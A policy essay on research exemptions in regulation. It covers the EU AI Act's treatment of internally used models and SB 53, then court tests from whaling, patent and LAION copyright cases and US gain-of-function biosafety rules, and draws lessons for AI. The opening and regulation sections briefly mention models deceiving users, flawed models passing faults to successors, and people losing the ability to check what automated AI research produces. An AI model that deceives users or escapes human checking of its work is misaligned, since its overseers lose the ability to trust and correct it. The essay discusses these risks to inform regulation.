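A company's case for a research exemption is strongest when it uses the model only to run experiments. It has a good claim to be doing science if the experiments investigate why models deceive their users, but probably not if they look for a cheaper way to train its next product. Even the deception study may not qualify, because the company must have developed the model specifically for research, and a general-purpose model is by definition good for many things. Pistillo raises the possibility that a research system could be exempt while the general-purpose model inside it is not, which would leave the most important duties in place.

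A model loses the exemption once it also writes production code, because research is no longer its sole purpose. Any useful model is likely to reach that point quickly. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that median use of Codex among active users was 56 times higher in June 2026 than in November 2025 in its research department, 32 times higher in customer support and 13 times higher in the legal department. A company could try to preserve the exemption by giving its researchers a separate copy of a model, but it would then have to show that the copy was specifically developed for research, which would be difficult if the two copies were identical.

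If the company later sells the model, its earlier plans determine whether the exemption covered the period before the sale. If it always meant to sell, research was never the sole purpose. Internal use before a sale can last months. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it, according to Pistillo. Willison (2026) noticed a steep rise in OpenAI's spending on AI per researcher in late July 2026 and guessed that staff had just gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra.

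Providers of models with systemic risk must manage those risks over the model's whole life, including its development before release, so a company that plans to sell a model has reason to assess its internal use from the start. If the market objection succeeds, a company that never sells its model has no such duty, and the lightest rules would apply to the models that outsiders scrutinize least.

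### California's law and the EU Code of Practice

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) avoids most of this argument by naming internal use. It requires large developers of frontier models to publish and follow a framework that covers, among other things, how they assess and manage catastrophic risk from "the internal use" of those models. They must also send summaries of their assessments of that risk to the state's Office of Emergency Services. These duties would cover all three uses above because they don't depend on the purpose of the work or on any sale.

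But SB 53 leaves the content of the framework largely to the developer. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models, which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the Act, is more specific about automated research. Its chapter on safety and security lists the ability "to automate AI research and development" as a source of systemic risk. Signatories must report how they have used a model, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. They must also describe the techniques they plan to use to develop the model over the next six months, including any help from other AI. They may proceed with developing or using a model only if they judge the systemic risks acceptable.

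These provisions fit a company that uses its own models to build new ones, and they define "use" to include the signatory's own use. But the Code is voluntary and can't extend the scope of the Act. If an unreleased model is outside the Act, a signatory can argue that the Code's commitments don't apply to that model either.

No Commission guidance from 2026 appears to settle the matter. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) found that the Commission's 2025 guidelines did little to explain the duties during development, although the AI Office, the Commission body that enforces these rules, had promised to clarify them. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* lists the topics of a later AI Office FAQ, and internal deployment isn't among them.

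The AI Office presented a review of AI developments, including the automation of AI research, to the Act's advisory forum on 16 November 2026, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. Since August it has had the power to demand documents and run its own evaluations, and it made its first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Hungary has proposed going further and placing EU safety teams inside the laboratories, according to Martino Lena (2026) in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*. If a company refuses to answer a request about an unreleased model, the dispute could become the first real test of the law.

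### Whether to leave internal research alone

The case against regulating internal models under the AI Act is that the Act grew out of product safety rules, which protect the people who buy or encounter a product. An internal model has no buyers, and the Act will apply in full if the company releases it. Rules that applied before release would make companies assess and document experiments that mostly fail. They might also lead companies to withhold internal tools from their European staff, in which case Europe would lose research jobs without anyone being safer.

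METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. A regulator that collected such information from every company would become an attractive target for spies.

There is also little evidence of serious harm so far. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models of mid-July 2026 was low. But it finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. The company and an outside reviewer thus read the same evidence differently, and the public cannot judge who is right because it has not seen most of that evidence.

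The argument for regulation is that some of the worst risks arise before release. Thieves can steal an unreleased model. A flawed model that helps to train its successor may pass on its faults, and people may lose the ability to understand or check what the systems are building. Product safety law is designed around the sale as the moment of danger, which poorly suits a model whose main effect is on other models. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that even OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has called for mandatory safety rules because of the dangers of accelerating progress.

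On balance the case for some regulation is stronger, but it supports only a few duties, such as risk assessment, protection against theft and confidential reports to a regulator. Companies that have signed the Code already do much of this work for the models they sell. Instructions for customers are unnecessary because there are no customers. Small, controlled experiments could stay exempt under something like the two REACH tests. The test of scale would matter more, because a regulator can more easily check how much computing power a project used than why the company ran it.

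## How courts judge a claim to be doing research

No court appears to have ruled yet on the "sole purpose" wording in the EU's AI Act. But judges have had to decide whether an activity was really research in disputes over whaling, patents and copyright. Those disputes produced three quite different tests, which lawyers are likely to use in the first AI case.

### Japan's whaling permits

The international whaling convention lets a government issue permits to kill whales "for purposes of scientific research", and exempts that whaling from its other rules. In 1982 the convention's members adopted a moratorium on commercial whaling. Japan objected, withdrew its objection in 1986 and began a research hunt in the Antarctic the following season. That programme killed more than 6,700 minke whales in 18 years. In 2005 Japan replaced it with a larger one, JARPA II. Australia sued Japan over the new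 programme in 2010.

The International Court of Justice's *Whaling in the Antarctic* (2014) compares the number of whales JARPA II planned to kill with the number it killed:

| Species | Target per year | Actual catch |
|---|---|---|
| Antarctic minke whale | 850, plus or minus 10% | 853 in 2005–06, about 450 in several later seasons, 170 in 2010–11 and 103 in 2012–13 |
| Fin whale | 50 | 18 in the first seven seasons together |
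| Humpback whale | 50 | None |

By the time of the judgment, the hunt had killed about 3,600 minke whales, but Japan could point to only two peer-reviewed papers. Both relied on whales caught during a feasibility study, and neither related to the programme's stated objectives.

Australia asked the court to define science by four criteria, including peer review and the use of lethal methods only where nothing else would work. The court replied that these criteria described well-conceived research but did not interpret the treaty's words, and it declined to offer its own definition. It asked instead whether the programme involved scientific research and whether, in its use of lethal methods, its design and implementation were reasonable in relation to its stated objectives. JARPA II passed the first test because its activities could "broadly be characterized as scientific research", but it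 failed the second.

The court could answer the second question without finding out what the Japanese government really wanted. It accepted that officials might have had other motives and that the treaty allowed Japan to sell the meat. But the research aims alone had to justify the number of whales killed, so Japan could not kill extra whales to pay for the science.

Japan's claim to be doing research failed largely because of its own figures. The new plan doubled the minke target and added two species, although its aims overlapped heavily with those of the old programme. Japan launched the new plan before the whaling commission's scientists had finished reviewing the old programme. The court found no evidence that Japan had studied whether non-lethal methods could replace some of the killing. The fin and humpback targets were too small to yield the information Japan said it needed. When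 catches fell far short of the plan, Japan kept the targets but maintained that the smaller catches could still produce meaningful results. This made it hard to explain why the plan called for 850 minke whales if a few hundred were enough.

The court voted twelve to four to order Japan to revoke the permits and issue no more under that programme. The ruling did not cover Japan's North Pacific hunt, and it allowed future whaling that met the treaty's terms (Payne, 2014, *Australia v. Japan*).

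Japan killed no whales in the Antarctic in the 2014–15 season. In October 2015 it narrowed its acceptance of the court's jurisdiction to exclude disputes about living resources of the sea. Two months later its ships returned under a new research plan to catch 333 minke whales a year, well under half the old target but more than three times the 2012–13 catch. In 2019 Japan left the whaling commission, gave up the Antarctic hunt and began openly commercial whaling in its own waters. The judgment therefore stopped one programme without ending the practice. When a court explains what is wrong with a project's design, the losing party can redesign it, and Japan also made sure that the same court would not examine the new version.

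### Duke University's laser laboratory

US patent law has an experimental use defence, which judges created in the nineteenth century. John Madey, a physicist, ran a laser laboratory at Duke University and personally owned two patents on equipment in it. Duke removed him as director in 1997, and he resigned the following year. Duke kept using the equipment, and Madey sued.

The trial court sided with Duke. It relied on a statement in the university's patent policy that Duke did not do research mainly to develop patents and commercial applications, and it expected Madey to prove that the use was not experimental.

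In *Madey v. Duke University* (2002), the Federal Circuit rejected both parts of that reasoning. The party invoking the defence must prove it. The defence protects only acts done "solely for amusement, to satisfy idle curiosity, or for strictly philosophical inquiry", and not those that further the user's "legitimate business", even if profit isn't the aim. Duke's business is teaching and research, and projects with no commercial application still serve it by educating students and staff, raising the university's standing and bringing in grants.

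Oddly, the more an organisation exists to do research, the less it can claim to be experimenting, so an amateur with a laser in a garage has a better case than a physics department. Saunders (2003) argued in the *Yale Law Journal* that the court was wrong to treat university research as a business interest in competing for prestige, students and grants. Cai's paper *Madey v. Duke University* concluded that the ruling had practically eliminated the defence for academic research. That seems right, although the Federal Circuit did not find Duke liable for using the lasers. It sent the case back for the trial court to apply the narrower test, and the Supreme Court declined to intervene in 2003.

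The strictness is easier to understand given that a research exception in patent law takes value from the patent holder. Laboratories are the main customers for a patented laboratory laser, so a broad exception would leave the patent almost worthless. An exemption from AI rules takes nothing comparable from a competitor or inventor. The risk falls on the public, and it depends on what the researchers do, whatever their line of business.

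If courts applied the "legitimate business" test to the AI Act, the research exemption would protect almost nobody, since nearly every laboratory that trains a model for science does so as part of its ordinary work. The ruling on the burden of proof is more useful, because companies decide for themselves whether the Act's exemption covers them. Requiring a company to show that its project qualifies would at least give it a reason to keep records.

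### The LAION dataset

LAION is a German non-profit association that publishes a free dataset of 5.85 billion image-text pairs, which people use to train image generators. CEPIC's *German Federal Court to Hear Landmark AI Training Copyright Case* (2026), a translation of a court press release by a trade body for picture agencies, describes how LAION built it:

1. LAION took an existing American dataset of image addresses and descriptions.
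2. It downloaded the images in the second half of 2021.
3. Software checked whether each description matched its image, and LAION discarded the poor matches.
4. For the rest, LAION saved the image's address and description in a new dataset. The images themselves are not in it.

One of the downloads was a preview of a photograph by Robert Kneschke, from the website of a stock photo agency that banned automated programs. Kneschke sued for breach of copyright.

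German copyright law has two exceptions that might cover the download. Section 44b lets anyone copy lawfully accessible works for text and data mining, which is automated analysis to find things like patterns and trends, unless the owner has reserved the right in machine-readable form. Section 60d lets non-commercial research organisations copy works for scientific research even if the owner has reserved the right. Claiming to do research therefore matters most when the owner has properly opted out.

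LAION won in Hamburg's regional court in September 2024 under the research exception. It won again on appeal in December 2025, under both that exception and the general one for text and data mining. The appeal court found that Kneschke, the photographer who sued, had not shown that a ban written in ordinary language was machine-readable in 2021. It also held that making the dataset was itself research, because the work was methodical and verifiable and aimed at later knowledge, even though LAION left others to produce most of that knowledge.

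The German test defines research broadly enough to cover a great deal of commercial data preparation, which is methodical, verifiable and done in the hope of learning something. The test's main limit is its requirement that the organisation be non-commercial and free of corporate control.

### The charge of data laundering

Critics think that limit is too easy to satisfy. *AI data laundering* (Baio, 2022) argues that companies avoid accountability, and possibly legal liability, by outsourcing data collection and model training to non-commercial bodies. The standard example is LAION, a non-profit whose dataset was partly funded by the company Stability AI, which then used parts of it for its image generator, Stable Diffusion. On this view, the company benefits from copying that a court might not have excused if the company had done it itself.

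The Hamburg appeal court reasoned that open release makes results available to everyone, including companies. According to the court's press release, Hanseatisches Oberlandesgericht's *KI und Urheberrecht* (2025), the decisive point was that no private company had a controlling influence over LAION. Section 60d denies a research organisation the exception only if a company has such influence and also gets preferential access to the results. A sponsor, however much it paid, does not have preferential access if it receives the dataset on the same day as everyone else.

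A better reply is that LAION publishes links, so a company that wants to train on the pictures has to download them again and needs its own legal justification for doing so. The Hamburg court did not provide one, because it treated later training as irrelevant to whether LAION's own copying was lawful. Companies can lose in court at that later stage. According to Mondaq's *Munich Court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT*, a Munich court refused to apply the mining exception to lyrics that OpenAI's models had memorised, because memorising a text is not mining it. In a separate judgment, Munich's regional court ordered a defendant not to copy five songs and the chorus of a sixth to train a music generator without the claimant's consent (LG München I, 2026).

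This reply is convincing for lists of links but less so for finished models. Baio's charge covers model training as well as data collection. If a university trains a model on copied pictures and publishes the weights, a company can build a product on them without downloading any pictures. The company may still be liable if the model has memorised particular works, as in the Munich lyrics case. Otherwise, the university did the copying under the research exception, and the company doesn't need an exception of its own.

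The Hamburg ruling may not stand. Germany's Federal Court of Justice heard Kneschke's appeal on 3 September 2026. According to Unternehmen-Heute's *Datensatz für KI-Training*, the presiding judge confirmed that the download was a copy, which left the question of whether an exception justified it. Kneschke's lawyer argued that comparing one picture with one caption is not data mining, because mining means analysing large amounts of data. LAION's lawyer called it a textbook example of data mining. According to Preiss (2026), in *Laion case could steer EU AI copyright reform*, the court was poised to refer the dispute, including the research exemption, to the EU's highest court. Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026) gives 17 December 2026 as the date of the German court's decision. A referral would delay the final answer, but that answer could bind courts across the EU.

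### The tests applied to one project

Suppose the Orrin Institute, a fictional non-profit, wants to know whether a model can detect early Parkinson's disease from a person's voice. The institute estimated from a pilot study that 40,000 recordings would be enough, but its research plan calls for 2 million. A company that makes voice assistants pays a third of the costs but has no say in the work and gets no early access. The institute publishes the model for anyone to use, and a year later the company builds it into a product that guesses its customers' age and state of health.

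Under the whaling test, Orrin has to explain why it needs fifty times as many recordings as its pilot suggested. It may have a good reason, such as the pilot having covered only one language. If it has none, the project fails the test, even though the Parkinson's study is real science. The sponsor's money does not by itself count against Orrin, just as the sale of whale meat did not by itself count against Japan, but the sponsor's wish for a bigger model does not justify collecting extra recordings.

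Orrin's claim to be doing research fails under *Madey* because research is its business, but succeeds in Hamburg because the work is methodical and no company controls the institute. The number of recordings makes no difference under *Madey* and little or none in Hamburg.

None of the three courts made the exemption depend on what other people later did with the results. Critics of data laundering want roughly that test, and under it Orrin would lose the exemption after a year. The table shows how the verdicts change with the facts, assuming Orrin has no good explanation for the 2 million recordings.

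| Version of the project | Design (whaling) | Institution's business (*Madey*) | Non-commercial and independent (Hamburg) | Later use (critics) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As described | Not exempt | Not exempt | Exempt | Not exempt once the product appears |
| Orrin collects only 40,000 recordings | Exempt | Not exempt | Exempt | Not exempt once the product appears |
| Orrin collects 40,000, but the sponsor controls it and gets the results first | Exempt | Not exempt | Not exempt | Not exempt once the product appears |
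| Orrin collects 40,000 and nobody builds a product | Exempt | Not exempt | Exempt | Exempt |

A research exemption should not depend on how others later use the work. When Orrin starts a project, it cannot know what a stranger will build from it, and the only sure way to keep companies from using its model would be to publish nothing. It makes more sense to put new duties on the company that turns the model into a product, as the AI Act mostly does already.

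The whaling test looks the most promising for AI, with the Hamburg question about corporate control added to catch the third version of the project. The question of who runs a project also arose over PredictIt, a US betting market set up in a university's name for research. The whaling test measures a project's scale against its own aims, so it could accept a very large experiment that needs to be large, whereas a fixed cap like the one-tonne limit in EU chemicals law could not. It would also help with the hardest case under the AI Act, a product trial that a company presents as a study. If the company says it is studying how pupils respond to automated grading, a regulator can ask why the study needs every school in a region and why the grades count, without first having to find a secret plan to sell the product.

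But Japan had published a plan with numerical targets, and the court could hold it to them. AI research is often more exploratory. A developer whose stated aim is to see what a larger model can do could justify almost any amount of computing power, and a court would have no pilot study or sample-size calculation to compare it with. The test is also slow. JARPA II had been running for more than eight years when the court ruled, while an AI company may train and retire several models in that time. The test would be of much use only if researchers wrote down their question and the scale it requires before they began, and a regulator could read the plan while the work was still going on.

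## Exemptions in the rules on dangerous biological research

US biologists who want federal money for risky experiments must submit their plans for officials to review before the research starts. The rules cover dual-use research in the life sciences, and the fiercest arguments have been about "gain of function". *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (Kuiken, 2022) defines this as any genetic change that gives an organism a new or enhanced ability. Most such work is harmless. The dispute is over the small share that could help a pathogen spread or make it deadlier, which the government has defined in five different ways since 2012.

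Almost all of these rules are conditions on federal grants. The main exception is the Federal Select Agent Program, which began after the 2001 anthrax attacks. It requires anyone who wants to work with any of nearly 70 listed pathogens and toxins to get government approval, whoever funds the work, and breaking its rules can be a crime.

### The list of 2012

The 2012 policy came out during a dispute over bird flu research. Laboratories in Wisconsin and the Netherlands had used money from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, to modify a bird flu virus so that it could spread between mammals. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a federal panel of outside experts, recommended against publishing the results but later changed its mind.

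The policy covered only research on 15 named agents that was likely to have one of seven effects, such as making the agent more harmful or more resistant to treatment. A companion policy in 2014 made universities and other institutions responsible for spotting such research and planning how to reduce its risks.

Wolinetz (2024) explains the list as a compromise in *Oversight of U.S. Taxpayer Funded High-Risk Virus Research*. Wolinetz, who used to run science policy at NIH, told the Senate that experts had argued for years over a definition, because broad definitions caught too many harmless studies and narrow ones missed dangerous ones.

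A list, like a size threshold, is easy to check but can be a poor guide to risk. All 15 agents on the list were already under the select agent rules, so the policy added scrutiny where controls were already tightest. The list included no coronaviruses. Wolinetz thinks it encouraged "checkbox compliance", because scientists who used none of the 15 agents could ignore the policy's purpose as well as its text. Still, the policy made laboratories think about how others might misuse their results, and by 2017 some institutions were reviewing research on agents that weren't on the list.

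### The funding pause of 2014

In 2014 federal laboratories had a series of safety lapses, including a mistaken transfer of live anthrax and the discovery of forgotten vials of smallpox. That October the White House paused funding for research likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more transmissible or more harmful. NIH identified 21 projects with such experiments.

The pause allowed exemptions for studies that met an urgent public health need. Early exemptions covered work on laboratory animals for studying MERS, a then newly discovered disease that kills about 35% of the people known to have it. Over the next three years, NIH exempted 10 of the 21 projects, five on influenza and five on MERS.

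So nearly half of the projects escaped the pause. The original description may have been too broad, since it covered work that health officials badly wanted. But NIH had chosen to fund these projects, and it also decided which were urgent.

### Three referrals in five years

The pause ended in December 2017, when the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), NIH's parent department, adopted a new framework. The framework replaced the list with a definition based on the danger a pathogen poses. A "potential pandemic pathogen" is one that would probably spread uncontrollably among people and cause serious illness or death. It counts as "enhanced" if someone has increased its ability to spread or to cause disease.

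The framework excluded three things:

- pathogens that occur in nature, however dangerous they are
- surveillance, such as collecting samples and reading their genetic sequences
- the development and production of vaccines, including work on fast-growing virus strains for manufacturing them.

These exclusions let health agencies track an outbreak and make vaccines without waiting for a committee. But the last two depend on the type of activity, so a project could qualify for them without anyone asking how dangerous it was.

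For everything else, staff at the agency considering a grant decided whether the work was "reasonably anticipated" to create, transfer or use an enhanced pathogen. If they thought so, they referred it to a review group in the department. The group weighed the risks and benefits and made a recommendation, which the agency could reject.

By September 2022 the group had received three proposals, all on influenza and all from one NIH institute, according to *Public Health Preparedness* (2023), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. Two were projects that the 2014 pause had stopped, and NIH let them continue. NIH funded the third after the applicants switched to methods that did not involve enhanced pathogens.

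Three referrals in five years could mean that this kind of research is rare. The NSABB had concluded in 2016 that only a small subset of gain-of-function work needed extra review, and the other main health agencies reported that they seldom or never funded such work. It could also mean that the agencies' staff were failing to refer proposals. The review group could not tell which, because it saw only the proposals that staff referred.

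GAO found that the framework did not specify how likely a result had to be before it was "reasonably anticipated". One expert told the auditors that some people might take the phrase to mean more likely than not and others to mean certain. HHS officials admitted that it was open to interpretation. NIH officials called the criteria well defined, although the institute that made all three referrals had instructed staff, in its own written guidance, to refer a proposal if in doubt.

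Outsiders could not check the process either. HHS kept the group's membership confidential, partly because staff had received threats over their supposed involvement in gain-of-function research. According to Wolinetz, review before funding is secretive by nature because grant applications contain unpublished ideas. *High Risk Research* (GAO, 2026) found that HHS had still not acted on GAO's 2023 recommendations to define the phrase and explain the reviews.

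### EcoHealth Alliance and the Wuhan experiments

EcoHealth Alliance, a New York non-profit, received an NIH grant in 2014 to study bat coronaviruses that might infect people. It passed about $600,000 of the grant to the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China. Part of the work tested whether modified bat viruses could infect human cells.

In 2016 NIH staff asked whether the funding pause applied to EcoHealth's work on bat viruses. EcoHealth argued that it did not, because the pause covered SARS and MERS viruses and the bat viruses were only relatives of SARS that nobody had shown to cause disease in people. NIH accepted this on the condition that EcoHealth stop and tell NIH if a modified virus grew more than ten times as well as its parent. After the 2017 framework replaced the pause, NIH decided that the work was not reasonably anticipated to create an enhanced pandemic pathogen and did not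 refer it to the department.

Critics such as Senator Rand Paul and Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University, disagreed. They thought that the pause covered close relatives of SARS, and that anyone who modified such viruses to learn whether they could infect human cells should expect some of them to become more dangerous.

In October 2021 NIH told Congress that mice infected with one modified virus had become sicker than mice infected with the original. It accused EcoHealth of breaking the terms of its grant by not reporting this promptly. EcoHealth replied that it had included the data in a progress report sent in April 2018. NIH still held that the framework did not apply, because the result was unexpected and the original bat viruses had not been shown to infect people. In 2024 NIH's principal deputy director, Lawrence Tabak, told a House committee that the agency had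 funded research in Wuhan that was gain-of-function in the generic sense of the term, but not in the sense the rules regulated.

The dispute became bitter because some politicians suspected that a leak from the Wuhan institute had caused the Covid-19 pandemic. NIH replied that the viruses in the study were too different from the pandemic virus to have been its source, and Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) also describes them as only distantly related to it. How the rule applied to the grant does not depend on how the pandemic began.

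NIH's reading is defensible given the framework's wording. The agency's condition shows that it thought a more dangerous virus was possible, but the framework required more than a possibility and did not specify how much more. But NIH was interpreting an unclear rule for a project it was already funding. A panel with no stake in the grant might have reached the same conclusion, and more people would have trusted it.

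In January 2025, HHS barred EcoHealth from federal funding for five years, mainly for late reporting and poor supervision of the Wuhan laboratory. These failures were much easier to prove than a breach of the framework.

### Boston University's hybrid virus

In October 2022 scientists at Boston University reported that they had made a hybrid, or chimeric, virus by combining the original Covid virus with the spike protein of the later Omicron variant. It killed 80% of the laboratory mice it infected. A British newspaper announced a deadly new strain, and an NIH official complained that the university should have discussed the experiments with the agency first.

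The university replied that it had no duty to tell NIH, Zimmer and Mueller (2022) reported in the *New York Times*. Its scientists had federal grants for related research, but the university had paid for these experiments itself. Its own safety committee and the city's health commission had approved them.

There was also disagreement about whether the hybrid was "enhanced". The framework did not specify which virus to compare it with. In these mice, the hybrid was weaker than the original virus, which had killed every mouse in earlier research, but much more dangerous than Omicron alone, which caused only mild illness. Syra Madad, a member of the NSABB, thought the study appeared to meet the criteria for review. Jesse Bloom, a virologist, did not consider the risk particularly high, because the coronavirus was already everywhere and had evolved well beyond the variants in the experiment.

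A month earlier, scientists at the US Food and Drug Administration had published a similar study. The agency had to follow the framework but argued that the study fell outside it because the aim was to understand the virus, not to make it more potent. That reading would have turned a test of likely results into a test of purpose, like the one in the EU AI Act's research exemption. Tom Inglesby of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security rejected the argument. In his view, the only question was whether the research could be expected to produce a more dangerous strain than exists in nature.

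Inglesby's reading is better because the framework was about what scientists might create, and a well-meant experiment can go wrong in the same way as a reckless one. But the university's argument about funding was stronger than the agency's argument about purpose, because the framework applied only to research that HHS was considering for funding.

The review could also miss experiments that scientists thought of after receiving a grant, because officials examined proposals before awarding the money and did not usually apply the framework afterwards. Inglesby pointed out that nobody was responsible for checking published research for work the review had missed, so such work was often discovered by chance.

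### The 2023 recommendations and the 2024 policy

The NSABB was already rethinking the framework when the Boston research made the news. Its final report in March 2023 recommended ending the blanket exclusions for surveillance and vaccine work. Such projects would go through the same test as others, with a faster route for urgent public health needs. The board also wanted the rules to cover pathogens that were only moderately deadly or transmissible. Covid had shown that a virus with a low death rate could still do enormous damage. The report also recommended oversight of research that receives no federal money.

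The proposal to end the exclusions seems right in principle. Most surveillance would pass easily, because collecting a virus does not make it more dangerous, and the few projects that did more than collect viruses would no longer be exempt just because they were labelled surveillance. The burden would fall on the many laboratories that had to show their work was harmless. Robert Garry, a virologist at Tulane University, told Zimmer and Mueller that scientists mainly wanted to know what paperwork to fill out so they could get on with helping the public.

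The White House responded in May 2024 with a policy that merged the 2012 and 2017 systems. The kinds of experiments on the old list became Category 1, and work on enhanced pandemic pathogens became Category 2. The policy applied to many more agents than the old list and paid more attention to threats to crops and livestock. According to Science, it was still narrower than an earlier proposal that had alarmed many researchers.

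Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long campaigned for stricter rules, gave the policy an A minus, according to Zimmer and Mueller (2024). He found it clearer than the old guidance but regretted that the public would not get detailed information about the risky projects.

The policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order directing officials to replace it and to suspend federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in the meantime. NIH suspended projects that June. According to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese news report, the government halted 40 projects, about half of them related to tuberculosis.

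### The ban of July 2026

The replacement, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), moves from review to prohibition. Federal agencies may not fund research that both seeks, achieves or carries a "substantial risk" of achieving one of seven outcomes and could cause serious harm to society. The outcomes closely follow the seven effects in the 2012 policy. The new policy drops the list of 15 agents, so in principle research on any pathogen can qualify.

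A scientist now goes through these steps:

1. Before applying for a grant, the scientist attests in writing whether the project is dangerous gain-of-function research or could become so. The university certifies the application.
2. If the project might qualify, the scientist and a university committee assess its risks and benefits and plan how to keep it from crossing the line.
3. A single government-wide board, independent of the agency that awards the grant, reviews the plan and recommends whether to fund it.
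4. If the work later appears to meet the definition, the scientist must stop at once and tell the agency within 24 hours.

The board may audit up to 25% of the attestations that a project is harmless, but there is no minimum, so the real rate could be close to zero. Scientists who make false attestations, and their universities, can lose their grants and be barred from new ones for up to five years.

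The policy addresses several old weaknesses. An agency is no longer the only judge of its own projects, and the duty to watch for danger continues after the grant is awarded. Research in a "country of concern" is now ineligible whatever the experiment, so a project like EcoHealth's in Wuhan would be rejected for its location alone. Location is far easier to check than how a virus is likely to behave.

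The policy is less successful at defining the boundary. Projects need review if experts would expect a listed outcome with "non-trivial likelihood", and become illegal to fund when the risk is "substantial". The policy defines the first term loosely and does not define the second. The ambiguity that the auditors found in "reasonably anticipated" therefore remains, but a scientist who misjudges the risk now faces a ban instead of a review.

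Vaccine work, similarly, no longer has a blanket exclusion. The policy includes a commitment not to prohibit essential medical products, but it also requires officials to weigh the benefits of such work against the possible harm, which suggests that they could refuse some of it. Agencies had until mid-November 2026 to issue guidance to research institutions. The 2025 suspensions continue until agencies have issued it and the review system is running.

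### The objection that broad rules stop useful work

Many microbiologists think the ban will do more harm than good. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports that the American Society for Microbiology warned the policy would weaken the country's response to outbreaks. The society's chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, would rather spend money on safer laboratories and better training. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins, thinks the policy is meant to discourage all infectious disease research.

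The tuberculosis projects are the best evidence for this objection. The disease spreads slowly and doctors can treat it, so it is an unlikely source of a sudden pandemic. 虎嗅网 reports that officials also stopped antibody studies that had no direct connection to a pathogen. Scientists often need to know how a germ becomes resistant to a drug to replace it, but conferring resistance to treatment is one of the seven outcomes.

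The benefits of the riskiest research are harder to establish. GAO reviewed the literature and interviewed eight experts, and found that gain-of-function research of concern had taught scientists how pathogens infect people. There was no broad agreement on how far it had led directly to vaccines or treatments. There was much less disagreement about the risk of an accident or deliberate misuse.

Lipsitch, who wanted stricter rules, also worries that officials could apply the new policy anywhere from too permissively to too restrictively, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. The objection therefore seems strong against the policy's wording and how officials carried out the suspensions, but weaker against a narrow ban on making likely pandemic viruses more dangerous. A broad rule can also be safer in practice than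 it looks if reviewers clear harmless projects quickly. The new board is supposed to decide within 90 days, but only "to the extent practicable".

### Research without federal money

The funding ban cannot stop a laboratory that doesn't need the funds. In 2016 and again in 2023, the NSABB recommended oversight regardless of who pays for the research, and the 2026 policy acknowledges in a footnote that stopping all such research would take further legislation. The table compares the last two systems, using a coronavirus as the example and omitting the select agent rules.

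| Project | 2017 framework | 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| A scientist with a federal grant plans to make the virus more dangerous | Review, if a pandemic pathogen is the likely result | Ineligible for funding, if serious harm could follow |
| A health agency collects the virus from bats and sequences it | Excluded | Outside, unless the work risks a listed outcome |
| A university with other federal grants pays for the first project itself | Outside | The university must assess the project and report it each year, but may continue |
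| A company with no federal money does the same | Outside | The government encourages similar checks |

The third row is the Boston University case. The university would now have to tell the government if its project met the definition, but the government would still lack authority over the project. The company in the last row does not have to tell anyone, although ignoring the policy could count against it if it ever applied for federal money.

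The select agent rules fill part of this gap, because they apply to private laboratories too. But they cover only listed agents, and officials hesitate to add a new pathogen during an outbreak. HHS officials told GAO that listing the Covid virus would have burdened the clinics that were testing and treating patients. The law allows HHS to lift the requirements in an emergency for no more than 60 days, so HHS had to choose between hampering the response and leaving the research less closely regulated.

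Newer rules also apply only to recipients of federal support. NIH (2026) has proposed a biosafety policy that would cover natural pathogens and toxins as well as genetic engineering, but only at institutions NIH supports. In November 2026 the White House told recipients of federal life science funding to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their orders. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* points out that suppliers with only private customers have little reason to pay for screening and can undercut those that do. Bills in both houses of Congress would extend screening to the whole market.

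Grant conditions became the usual tool because agencies can write them without a new law and change them easily. They also work well on universities, which depend on federal money and follow the conditions almost as if they were law. Ebright told Zimmer and Mueller that recommendations would achieve nothing unless regulations gave them legal force. His claim is largely true of privately funded companies but overstated for universities.

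### Which lessons carry over to AI

Self-classification is the closest parallel between the biology rules and AI law. Biologists and AI developers both judge their own projects and have a reason to choose the answer that means less work. US biology policy now requires a signed attestation and a second signature from the institution, penalizes lying, and allows random audits. The EU AI Act's research exemption has none of these safeguards. An AI regulator could copy them with little effort, though it should set a minimum rate for the audits.

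As with biological research, an exemption for AI research that depends on the project's plan can miss the danger, because developers cannot fully predict what a model will be able to do before they train it. The condition on EcoHealth's grant offers a partial remedy, because it named a measurable result that required the work to stop. An exempt AI project could similarly have to stop if its model reached a certain score on a test of dangerous capabilities. The regulator would need to see the results, since NIH and EcoHealth ended up arguing about who had reported what and when. AI has the advantage that a developer can test a trained model before letting anyone else use it, whereas a dangerous virus is a hazard as soon as it exists. However, a thief could steal the model before the tests are finished.

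Tying the rules to public funding would work much worse for AI than for pathogen research, because the government funds a large share of pathogen research while companies pay for most of the work of training the largest AI models. Conditions on grants would therefore bind university laboratories but miss the developers of the most powerful systems. Laws such as the EU AI Act and California's SB 53 avoid this problem by placing duties directly on developers.

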